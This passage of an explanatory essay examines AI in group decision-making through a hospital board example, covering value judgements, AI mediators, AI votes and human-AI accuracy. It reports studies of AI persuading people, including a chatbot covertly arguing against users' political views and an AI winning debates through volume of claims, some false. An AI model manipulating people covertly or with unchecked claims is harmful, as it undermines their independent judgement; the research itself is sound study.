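Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.35 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.35, and someone must decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view did not match how people usually practise science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

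Betz proposes a solution that does not need exact probabilities. Analysts can weaken a claim until it is practically certain. If they cannot defend a probability of 0.35, they can give a range, and if they cannot defend a range, they can report that the evidence does not rule out a serious risk. They can also make a claim conditional, such as "if you accept these error rates, the unit is unsafe". Betz models this approach on the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and matches the form of a finding to the level of understanding behind it.

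Douglas objects that even a statement of uncertainty can be wrong, so the analyst still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that analysts can keep hedging until the statement is as well established as the fact that coal burns, and that nobody needs a value judgement to rely on a statement like that.

Betz seems right that such statements exist, but they may not be much use to a board. A finding that closure could make births safer or more dangerous is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help five members decide how to vote. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), argues that the form in which advisers have to report makes value judgements unavoidable. For example, if the board's standard paper has boxes for low, medium and high risk, somebody has to decide which box 0.35 belongs in. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the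 Value Free Ideal* likewise argues, against Betz, that even the IPCC has to translate its claims.

### Choices of data, target and model

Jeffrey's and Betz's replies work best when the analyst is uncertain about a fact. An analysis also involves other kinds of choices, and hedging helps with some more than others.

Ten years of hospital records will include some injuries whose cause is unclear. Suppose the AI puts the probability that the unit is unsafe at 0.15 when leaving those cases out, 0.35 when counting half of them, and 0.55 when counting them all. If it picks one method without saying so, it has partly made the board's decision. Betz would have the AI report all three figures and explain why they differ, so that the members can see that the doubtful cases matter and perhaps ask a doctor to review them.

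The target variable, the quantity that the AI predicts or tries to improve, is a harder problem. If the target is harm to mothers and babies inside the small unit, closure automatically looks best, because a closed unit has no births and the target leaves out births in ambulances. The AI's prediction could be perfectly accurate, with no uncertainty to report, and still mislead the board.

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe this problem in planning delivery routes. Analysts usually minimise distance or time, because these are the classic measures of a good route, and rarely consider where the driver wants to stop for lunch. This mattered less when people planned routes by hand, because they could not find the very shortest route and so drivers kept some slack. An algorithm that pursues the same goal far more effectively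 can remove that slack, and with it drivers' time for recovering or talking to each other.

This could happen when the hospital redraws its ambulance routes. Suppose one plan has an average journey of 32 minutes and a longest journey of 70, while another has an average of 35 and a longest of 50. An AI told to minimise the average will pick the first plan and leave one village 70 minutes from help. The board exists to decide questions such as whether that is fair to the village, but its members may see only the finished timetable.

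The choice of model lies somewhere between the other two. Scientists in the dioxin research had to choose between a model in which doses below some threshold do no harm and one in which harm rises in proportion to the dose. The hospital's AI would face a similar choice about travel time. If its records contain no journey longer than 30 minutes, it cannot tell from them whether the danger keeps rising steadily up to 50 minutes or jumps at some point. Running both models is honest, but the members must still decide which error they would rather risk.

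Betz's answer for target variables is to state the value assumption openly, as in "if the board cares most about the average journey, the first plan is better". He notes that Douglas recommends the same practice, so the two sides differ less on this point than their conclusions suggest. But analysts can state only the assumptions they have noticed. Bellenguez and colleagues observe that analysts tend to see new problems in terms of the methods they already know, and the people who use the results may never learn that another target was possible.

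AI makes part of Betz's programme much easier. He conceded that scientists may lack the resources to find every uncertainty and rerun the analysis for each. Combining three ways of treating the data with two targets and two models gives twelve results, and an AI can produce twelve hundred almost as easily. The members can't read that many, so someone has to choose which results go in the board paper. That selection can hide a value judgement, just as a summary of residents' letters can hide a fact.

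### What happens when a group hands over one question

Even a purely factual question can unexpectedly change a group's decision. Suppose the board asks a committee of three members, A, B and C, to decide whether to close the unit. They agree to close it only if it is unsafe and patients have adequate alternatives. Each member forms a view on both points and votes accordingly.

| | Is the unit unsafe? | Are the alternatives adequate? | Close it? |
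|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

A majority thinks the unit is unsafe, and a majority thinks the alternatives are adequate. By the committee's own rule the unit should close, but a majority votes against closure. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma: the group is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. This matters if an organised group can be an agent with its own beliefs and goals, and List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies and courts are such agents. It also matters to the chair, who has to explain at the town hall why the unit is staying open.

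Now suppose the members let an AI decide whether the unit is unsafe, and its answer is yes. A and B already thought so. C had thought the unit was safe, but now accepts the AI's answer, still thinks the alternatives are adequate, and so votes to close. Closure passes by 2 to 1, so the AI's answer reversed the decision even though the majority already agreed with it.

The committee could have reached the same result without an AI by voting on each question separately and applying its rule to the majority answers. By handing over one question, it made part of that change in procedure, perhaps without realising it. It would also have reversed its decision if it had instead asked the AI whether the alternatives were adequate and the AI had said yes, because B would then have voted to close the unit. If the AI had answered no to whichever question it was given, all three members would have voted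 to keep the unit open.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on why C said no. If C had misread the records, the AI corrected a mistake. But C may have accepted the 0.35 estimate and thought it too low to treat the unit as unsafe. If C's threshold is 0.5 and the AI's yes depends on a threshold of 0.2, C has adopted someone else's weighting of the two mistakes, believing it was a fact. If the AI had reported only the 0.35, as Jeffrey would have wanted, C would still have voted no and closure would still have failed. Reporting probabilities therefore preserves group members' disagreements about values, even if it can't remove every value judgement from the analysis.

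### Showing several weightings and setting thresholds early

The board can ask the AI to show how its recommendation changes with the members' values. Using the three estimates from the doubtful injuries, the results might look like this:

| How much worse it is to keep an unsafe unit than to close a safe one | Action threshold | Estimate of 0.15 | Estimate of 0.35 | Estimate of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
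| Equally bad | 0.50 | Keep | Keep | Close |
| Twice as bad | 0.33 | Keep | Close | Close |
| Four times as bad | 0.20 | Keep | Close | Close |
| Nine times as bad | 0.10 | Close | Close | Close |

Each member can find the row closest to their own view and see which facts would change their vote. The doubtful injuries could change the vote of someone who thinks the mistakes are equally bad, but not of someone in the bottom row. The number of cells that favour closure is meaningless because it depends on which rows the AI included. The members should therefore choose the weightings and the target variable themselves.

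Members should also choose the thresholds before they see the estimates. A member who wants to save the unit and already knows that the estimate is 0.35 can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 0.4. Uygun Tunç and Tunç, who otherwise defend value-free science, note that fixing the standard of evidence in advance removes one obvious kind of arbitrariness. *Analytic Abduction* builds this into its procedure. The people in charge set a threshold according to the stakes, and until an explanation of the situation passes it, the system presents the competing explanations and the evidence that would decide between them. The paper demonstrates the idea on an epidemic and on cyberattacks but does not test whether it helps real groups decide better.

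For the hospital, the chair could ask each member privately how many needless closures they would accept to avoid leaving one unsafe unit open. A member who answers four has a threshold of 0.2, meaning they would vote to close the unit if the probability that it is unsafe were above 0.2. The members do not have to agree on a threshold. If their five thresholds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and they all accept the AI's estimate, closure gets the three votes it needs whenever the estimate is above 0.3. The board then knows before the analysis arrives which estimates would lead it to close the unit, and the members at 0.5 and 0.6 can try to persuade the member at 0.3 to raise their threshold.

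Thresholds set early can also bind a group too tightly. Agrawal and colleagues point out that full automation requires people to specify their judgement in advance, and that such systems are brittle when the stakes are high. The analysis may reveal new information, such as a plan to cut the number of ambulances, that would make closing a safe unit much worse than the members had assumed. It therefore seems better to treat the thresholds as a starting point for the vote than as a rule that replaces it. Members can depart from their own figures, but should have to tell the others what has changed.

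## AI in the group's discussion

Once the board's members know which facts and values divide them, they have to discuss their differences. An AI can join that discussion as a mediator that helps them find a shared position, or as an adviser that argues for a particular one. The mediator chooses the words that everyone else reacts to, so mediating may not be safer than arguing, even though it looks safer.

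### How an AI drafts a shared position

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their mediator, the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The members of a group do not talk to each other. Each deals privately with the mediator, and one question takes about 15 minutes:

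1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. A language model turns the opinions into many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and passes on the statements that do best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the winner becomes the draft.
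6. Each member criticises the draft in private. The system writes revised versions, the members rank those, and they then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The rule for counting the predicted ballots must prevent near-copies from splitting the vote, because a language model can easily write five versions of the same statement. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats each of the others wins.

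Suppose the AI drafts three statements for the hospital board: close the unit now, close it once two more ambulances are running, or keep it open for a year with a shared night rota.

| Member | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician | Close now | Close later | Keep |
| Accountant | Close now | Close later | Keep |
| Chair | Close later | Keep | Close now |
| Nurse | Keep | Close later | Close now |
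| Town's representative | Keep | Close later | Close now |

"Close later" beats each of the other statements by 3 to 2, although only the chair puts it first. The system can therefore find a compromise that a count of first choices would miss. But if the model had wrongly predicted that the chair preferred "keep" to "close later", "keep" would have won, and the members might never have seen the compromise.

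### What the Habermas Machine achieved

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, of whom 439, in 75 groups, took part in the comparison with human mediators. One member of each group acted as mediator. These members had some training and were promised a bonus for each winning statement, but they were not professionals. The comparison also left out the round of criticism. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements, but members still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements, but no fairer as summaries.

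Members' opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous about a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. Opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so much of the effect may come from private mediation itself rather than from the AI.

Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the drafts revised after criticism. Even so, members' own opinions shifted more often towards the majority than away from it.

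These early results come from a system built on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. Later work has paid more attention to what high endorsement can hide.

### Agreement that hides a conflict

Vague statements are easy to endorse. "Every mother in the district should have safe care within reach" might win all five votes on the hospital board without settling anything. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several critics of the Habermas Machine who share this worry. Volpe argues that seeking consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that a designer who decides what the system should maximise has already taken a view on what deliberation is for.

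Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. Members may endorse it because it records their disagreement fairly. For the hospital, such a statement might say that all five members think night cover is too thin, but that two of them would not accept a 50-minute drive to fix it. This would help the board, but a system that maximises endorsement will not necessarily produce one.

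Zaghouani would therefore change what the system maximises. Each draft would have to name the conflicts that remain, and the system would choose the draft with the highest score:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main groups of opinion, diversity does the same for minority groups, and erasure measures how much important criticism the draft leaves out. The weights α, β, γ and δ set how much each measure counts, and erasure is subtracted from the total. Suppose the vague statement scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.4 for coverage, 0.2 for diversity and 0.7 for erasure, while the frank one scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The vague statement scores higher on endorsement alone, but if all four weights are 1, the frank one has the higher total, 2.0 to 0.8. The weights are value judgements, so Zaghouani wants participants' representatives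 to help agree limits on them before the discussion starts.

### Personal testimony and losers' consent

Even a frank statement leaves out the people behind the opinions. A woman who gave birth at the roadside in January can tell the board things that "two members oppose a longer drive" does not convey. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants in private mediation lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on their work, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

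*AI and Collective Decisions* studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the result as legitimate. In the experiment, 181 American crowd workers voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and all of them were on the losing side every time. Some had already done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views. Some saw a chart that arranged interviewees by their predicted support for the proposal, and could click on a person to hear clips of them speaking.

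The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller and less certain, at 0.34. The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on their trust. Among people who had been interviewed, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took defeat harder.

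The decisions were simulated, and the researchers chose which interviewees appeared so that the crowd matched the result. Supporters of the higher wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. The chart therefore built trust in outcomes that the researchers had fixed in advance. A hospital manager could do the same by choosing recordings carefully, so residents' acceptance would be weak evidence that the board had treated them fairly. To judge that, residents would also need to know who chose the recordings and how.

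### Challenging the draft

The AI may also misrepresent a member's position. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, the model predicted people's positions with 82% accuracy on average. Participants who saw the chart could dispute their own placement on it.

Zaghouani proposes much stronger controls. The system would link every clause of a draft to the contributions behind it. To test a link, it would delete the contribution, rewrite the draft and check whether the clause changed. A member who felt misrepresented could challenge the clause and choose from two or three new wordings. A fifth of the active participants could force the group to reconsider, so on a five-member board any one member could do so. Human facilitators could veto a draft if they gave reasons, and nothing would count as the group's position until the members had voted for it.

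Zaghouani reports no results for this design but outlines a trial with about 750 people that would compare it with human facilitators and with an AI mediator that lacks these controls. It is unclear whether tracing clauses to their sources would increase or reduce trust. Zaghouani warns that tracing could make people less candid, and the risk is greatest in a small group. If the system links a clause about staff resignations to one contribution, all five board members will know that the nurse wrote it.

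### Speaking for people who are absent

Some people the closure would affect cannot challenge anything, such as the women who will give birth in the district in 15 years, many of whom are now children. The board could ask an AI to speak as one of these women. This might remind members of something they had forgotten, such as how hard it is to reopen a unit after its midwives have left.

Adding a simulated mother to the board's discussion would not give real mothers a representative. The town's representative speaks for people who can instruct her, complain about her and eventually replace her. The simulated mother has no such tie to anyone. Her words are a prediction of what a certain kind of person would say, rather than testimony about what happened to somebody. The prediction depends on how that person was described, so if a manager asks for "a young mother who cares about safety", she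 will talk to the board about safety.

With living people, the board can at least check the prediction by asking them. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions for whole groups in *To Mask or to Mirror*. In their study, 748 people in groups of four discussed a survival exercise and elected a leader, whose score would determine the group's reward. In some groups, members saw each other's names and genders, and in others they saw only animal aliases. The researchers then gave language models the members' profiles and transcripts of their discussions, and had the models hold the same elections.

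When names and genders were visible, people elected men in 65% of groups, although men and women did equally well at the task. On average, the elected leaders scored 14.5% below the best member of their group. Google's Gemini chose the same leader as the people in 46% of these groups, compared with 25% by chance, and its leaders fell short of the best member by a similar amount. Anthropic's Claude rarely chose the same leader as the people, but its leaders were only about 2% below the best, partly because its simulated members often tied for the top score. When the models received no personal profiles, their choices no longer matched those of the human groups.

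Qian and colleagues used small models from April 2025, and newer ones may imitate people better. But their results also raise a problem that better imitation will not solve, because an accurate simulation of a group reproduces its prejudices and a corrected one no longer shows what the group would have chosen. When the simulated people do not exist yet, nobody can tell whether the board is hearing an accurate simulation or a corrected one. It seems safer to treat the simulated mother as a source of questions, and to count a point only if a board member is willing to adopt it as their own.

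### Whether to consult the AI before or after talking

The board also has to decide when to bring the AI into the discussion. If members see its output at the start, they may never form views of their own, but by the end they may have already settled on an answer and ignore the output.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, compared showing teams an AI's answer before and after they had agreed on their own, using 19 logic puzzles and teams of four students. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 13 of the puzzles, or 68%. Every student first answered alone. Some teams then saw the AI's answer and discussed it for two minutes. Others discussed the puzzle for one minute, agreed on an answer, and had one more minute to reconsider it with the AI's advice.

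| | Before discussion or AI advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI before discussion | 58% correct | 79% correct |
| Discussion before AI | 50% correct | 75% correct |

The teams that talked first relied less on the AI. Its wrong answers misled them less often, but they also rejected its right answers more often. Neither order was clearly better. The experiment had only six or seven teams, and those that saw the AI's advice first had twice as long to consider it. Students who worked alone with the AI got 69% right, about the same as the AI, so discussion seems to have mattered more than the order.

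Natali and colleagues stress the value of having each person answer privately before anything else happens. The hospital board could do this whichever order it chose for the later steps. Each member would write down a provisional vote and the main reason for it before reading the AI's view. The AI could still change members' minds, but they could later see whether it had.

### An adviser that argues

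An adviser that recommends closure will probably also give reasons, and current models are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had paid time to research them.

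| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

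The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

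Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that AI persuasion had a much weaker effect when the AI had to hide its purpose. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

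Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. The subject came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. But even among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose conversations offered more openings for it were no more persuaded. This may be because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on the subject in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users still rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased.

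A board meeting is much closer to the open conversation. Closure is on the agenda, so an AI adviser does not have to wait for an opening, and it can argue at length because members expect it to. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does not help the board much if it votes on the evening of the discussion, when the effect is still at full strength. The midwives may have left by the time it wears off.

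In a small group, one person changing their mind can also change the decision. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Suppose three of the five board members oppose closure and each talks separately to an AI that argues for it. If each independently had a 48% chance of switching, the chance that at least one would switch and give closure a majority would be 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. With human persuaders, it would be 56% to 71%.

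The real figures for a board would probably be lower. Its members know the subject, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. They also have to defend their votes and can hear each other's objections, and neither experiment tested these conditions. But if all five consult the same adviser, its errors will push them in the same direction.

Both experiments suggest limiting how much the adviser can say. The board could allow it five claims for each option, with sources, and have someone check them before the meeting. It should also use a separate system as mediator, so that the AI that argued for closure doesn't also write the statement of what the members have in common.

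### Conditions for legitimate assistance

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, sets out conditions under which a group may legitimately use AI in ethical deliberation. They rest on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew between discovery, which is how people come up with an idea, and justification, which is how they show that it is sound. Rivelli would let AI help with discovery but give its output no weight in justification. For the hospital board, the five conditions would work like this:

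- Named people supply the values, such as how much extra risk is acceptable for the sake of access, and endorse the final justification.
- The AI may suggest and draft options, but "the AI recommended it" never counts as a reason.
- The AI's proposal takes the form of explicit steps that people can check, such as "close the unit if births stay below 250 for two years and two more ambulances are running".
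- People debate the proposal without the AI, and record their reasons and any dissent under their own names.
- The board monitors the results and must revise or reverse the decision if they differ from what it expected.

Rivelli mainly argues that values cannot come from the machine alone. Data about what people do, or even about what they say is right, does not settle what anyone ought to do. Every learning system also depends on built-in assumptions that somebody chose, and applying a general principle to a particular case requires judgement from people who know the situation.

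The first two points show that humans must make a choice at some point, but the company that trained the model could have made it. To show that the choice belongs to the hospital's board, Rivelli needs a further premise about who is entitled to decide for the district. The third point depends partly on how well AI can judge particular situations, which may change.

The persuasion experiments raise a more practical problem. A member who spent an hour with the AI during discovery will bring its arguments into the debate, perhaps believing they are her own. Rivelli deals with this in part by having some people work with the AI and others judge its proposals. Two of the hospital's managers could develop the options with the AI, and the five members could then debate the written proposal among themselves. The members would still read the AI's arguments, but it could not reply to their objections.

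## Who makes the final choice

After the discussion, the hospital board has to turn five opinions into one decision. The members can treat the AI's recommendation as advice and choose for themselves, vote only on whether to accept its proposal, count its answer as a vote, or let it settle certain matters within limits they have set. These arrangements differ most when members are too busy to act.

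| Arrangement | At the hospital | If the members do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People choose after advice | The AI recommends closure, and members may vote for any option. | The unit stays as it is. |
| People approve | The AI proposes closure, and members vote yes or no. | The unit stays as it is. |
| People can veto | Closure takes effect after 14 days unless three members object. | The unit closes. |
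| The AI votes | The board counts the AI's answer along with the members' votes. | It depends on how many members must take part for a vote to be valid. |
| The AI decides within limits | The AI moves ambulances between stations, provided no village is more than 50 minutes from help. | The ambulances move. |

### Choosing, approving and vetoing

A yes-or-no vote gives the members the final say but doesn't let them choose between alternatives. Suppose four of the five would prefer to keep the unit open with a night rota shared with the larger hospital, and rank closure second and the present arrangement last. If the AI proposes closure, these four approve it, because rejecting it would leave the unit as it is. In a vote among all three options, they would have chosen the shared rota. A board that votes on the AI's proposals therefore needs the right to amend them or ask for another option.

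A veto rule also treats members who don't read a proposal as if they had consented to it. Suppose all five members would object to a proposal if they read it, and each independently has a 60% chance of reading it before the deadline. At least three, the number needed for a veto, read it 68% of the time, so the proposal takes effect in the other 32% of cases even though nobody supports it. Under an approval rule, failing to read a proposal can only delay a decision. Delay can also do harm, for example if the unit really is unsafe, so a veto makes most sense where waiting is harmful and the result is easy to reverse.

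### The accuracy case for an AI vote

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI a vote on its board, and there is a mathematical argument for doing so. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much each vote should count if a group wants to be right as often as possible. They considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start, both mistakes are equally bad, and the voters make their mistakes independently. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is then

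w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the odds that the voter is right. Independent votes multiply the odds in favour of an answer, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. So the group can add the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

A board member who is right 70% of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and a weight of 0.847. An AI that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 and a weight of 2.944. If all five members disagree with the AI, their combined weight of 4.236 overrules it. If one member sides with the AI, the two have a combined weight of 3.792 against the other four members' 3.389, and they win. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 98.6%, its weight exceeds 4.236 and the members cannot overrule it.

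| AI's accuracy | AI's weight, in members' votes | Members needed to outvote it | Accuracy of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | Four | 88.1% |
| 90% | 2.6 | Four | 92.5% |
| 95% | 3.5 | Five | 95.6% |
| 99% | 5.4 | Impossible | 99.0% |

An AI that is right 80% of the time is less accurate than a simple majority of the five members, which is right 83.7% of the time, but adding the AI's vote raises the group's accuracy to 88.1%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the members add only 0.6 percentage points to its accuracy. Giving this AI one ordinary vote and letting it break ties would result in 94.7% accuracy, slightly worse than following the AI every time. The case for giving an AI a vote is therefore strongest when it is roughly as accurate as the people, and at higher accuracy the same reasoning favours letting the AI decide.

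The formula also requires the board to know how accurate the AI is, and a small test gives only a rough figure. If the AI answered 95 of 100 past questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Its weight would then be roughly 2.5 to 4.5 votes, so the board would not know whether four members should be able to outvote it.

Independence is even harder to secure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. As with a shared summary, members who adopt the AI's forecast before voting add no judgement of their own. This is another reason to collect their answers before they see the AI's.

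### Questions with no agreed answer

The board can establish that an AI is 95% accurate only by comparing its answers with the correct ones. It can do that for a forecast of births, but not for the choice between safety and access. Some philosophers think that questions like this have correct answers, but even if they are right, the board has no agreed way to score the AI, so it cannot work out the AI's accuracy, p.

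The board could instead measure how often the AI agreed with past decisions of hospital boards. A high score would show that the AI resembles earlier boards, including any that habitually gave remote villages too little weight. The board could also survey residents five years later, but this would measure satisfaction with the outcome and would leave out the women who had moved away.

Under the formula, if the obstetrician is right about medical risk 80% of the time and the accountant 60%, her vote should count 3.4 times as much as his. Most boards would reject this. They usually give members equal votes because each member is entitled to an equal say or represents people who are, so the town's representative keeps a full vote even if they are bad at forecasting. A board that gives an AI a vote because it is accurate is applying a standard that it does not apply to its own members.

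Some groups, such as a panel of doctors reading scans, exist mainly to get facts right, and unequal weights are reasonable for them. The hospital board could also use a weighted vote to forecast births and then hold an ordinary vote of its five members on closure.

### How well people decide with AI advice

Usually the AI advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the experiments gave 370 comparisons in total.

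People working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was larger, at 0.54, when the AI alone was better than people alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the difference. The experiments used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time, but gave people different things to judge.

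| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who can recognise most birds notices when the AI has named the wrong one. But someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for overruling the AI and is often wrong when they do.

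Most of these experiments used AI older than today's language models, so the figures are now largely of historical interest. The trend was also unclear at the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

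Using AI to do the review could have introduced errors, so Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers looked relevant and 83% of the decisions about which to include, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, most of the experiments probably used models weaker than those available in late 2026.

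In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for boards. This result is exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

Applying any of this to a board takes some caution, because "human-AI team" covers very different groups. Hughes and Habli point out that researchers use the term both for one person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building and for two people and an AI on a reconnaissance flight. For the board's factual questions, though, the evidence fairly consistently suggests that when the AI is clearly better at a forecast, letting people make the final decision on it tends to reduce accuracy. A board that keeps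 the final decision on such a forecast therefore needs a reason other than accuracy.

### When experts override the AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that people discount AI advice when it is right. This problem gets less attention than automation bias.

Courts have the longest record of people making the final choice with advice from an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes the first randomised trial of a risk score that helps judges decide what to do with defendants awaiting trial. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and the trial found no overall effect. Several other studies it reviews also report that people frequently override such tools. One found that some judges did better than the algorithm. In a laboratory experiment, however, participants with algorithmic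 advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

How often an official can usefully override an AI depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 95 of 100 cases, and an official overrides it in 30. Even if the official catches all five of the AI's mistakes, the other 25 overrides turn right answers into wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 75%. If the AI were right in only 70 cases, 30 well-chosen overrides could in principle correct every mistake.

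Counting every override as an error would be unfair to many judges, because a recommendation to detain someone combines a prediction with a value judgement. A judge may accept the tool's prediction but require a higher risk before jailing someone, which is a disagreement about values and not a mistake about facts. A record of overrides is therefore useful only if it shows whether the judge disagreed with the prediction or the value judgement each time.

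People also find it hard to give advice the right weight. The voting formula requires them to treat advice as evidence of a known strength. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from an image whether a person was over 21, and an AI gave them its view in words. The experiment suggests that people may not treat a verbal recommendation from an opaque system this way. The 69 participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) made forecasts about a municipal task and revised them after seeing two AI recommendations. On average, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. That would be sensible if all three forecasts were equally accurate and had unrelated errors, but too much if both AI systems were far more accurate.

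People may also become less receptive to an AI that always gives advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared people whose AI advised them every time with people whose AI sometimes declined to answer. Among experts who received constant advice, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. Among experts whose AI had sometimes abstained, it went from 60.6% to 67.2%, and an exploratory analysis found that their final answers were more often correct. Non-experts showed no such benefit. This suggests that the hospital's AI should tell the obstetrician when its records are too limited to support an estimate, so that she still pays attention when it gives one.

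### Formal and real authority

Members who never override the AI still have the final say, but they may have little real authority. Their real authority depends on what they can check, as shown by Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority.

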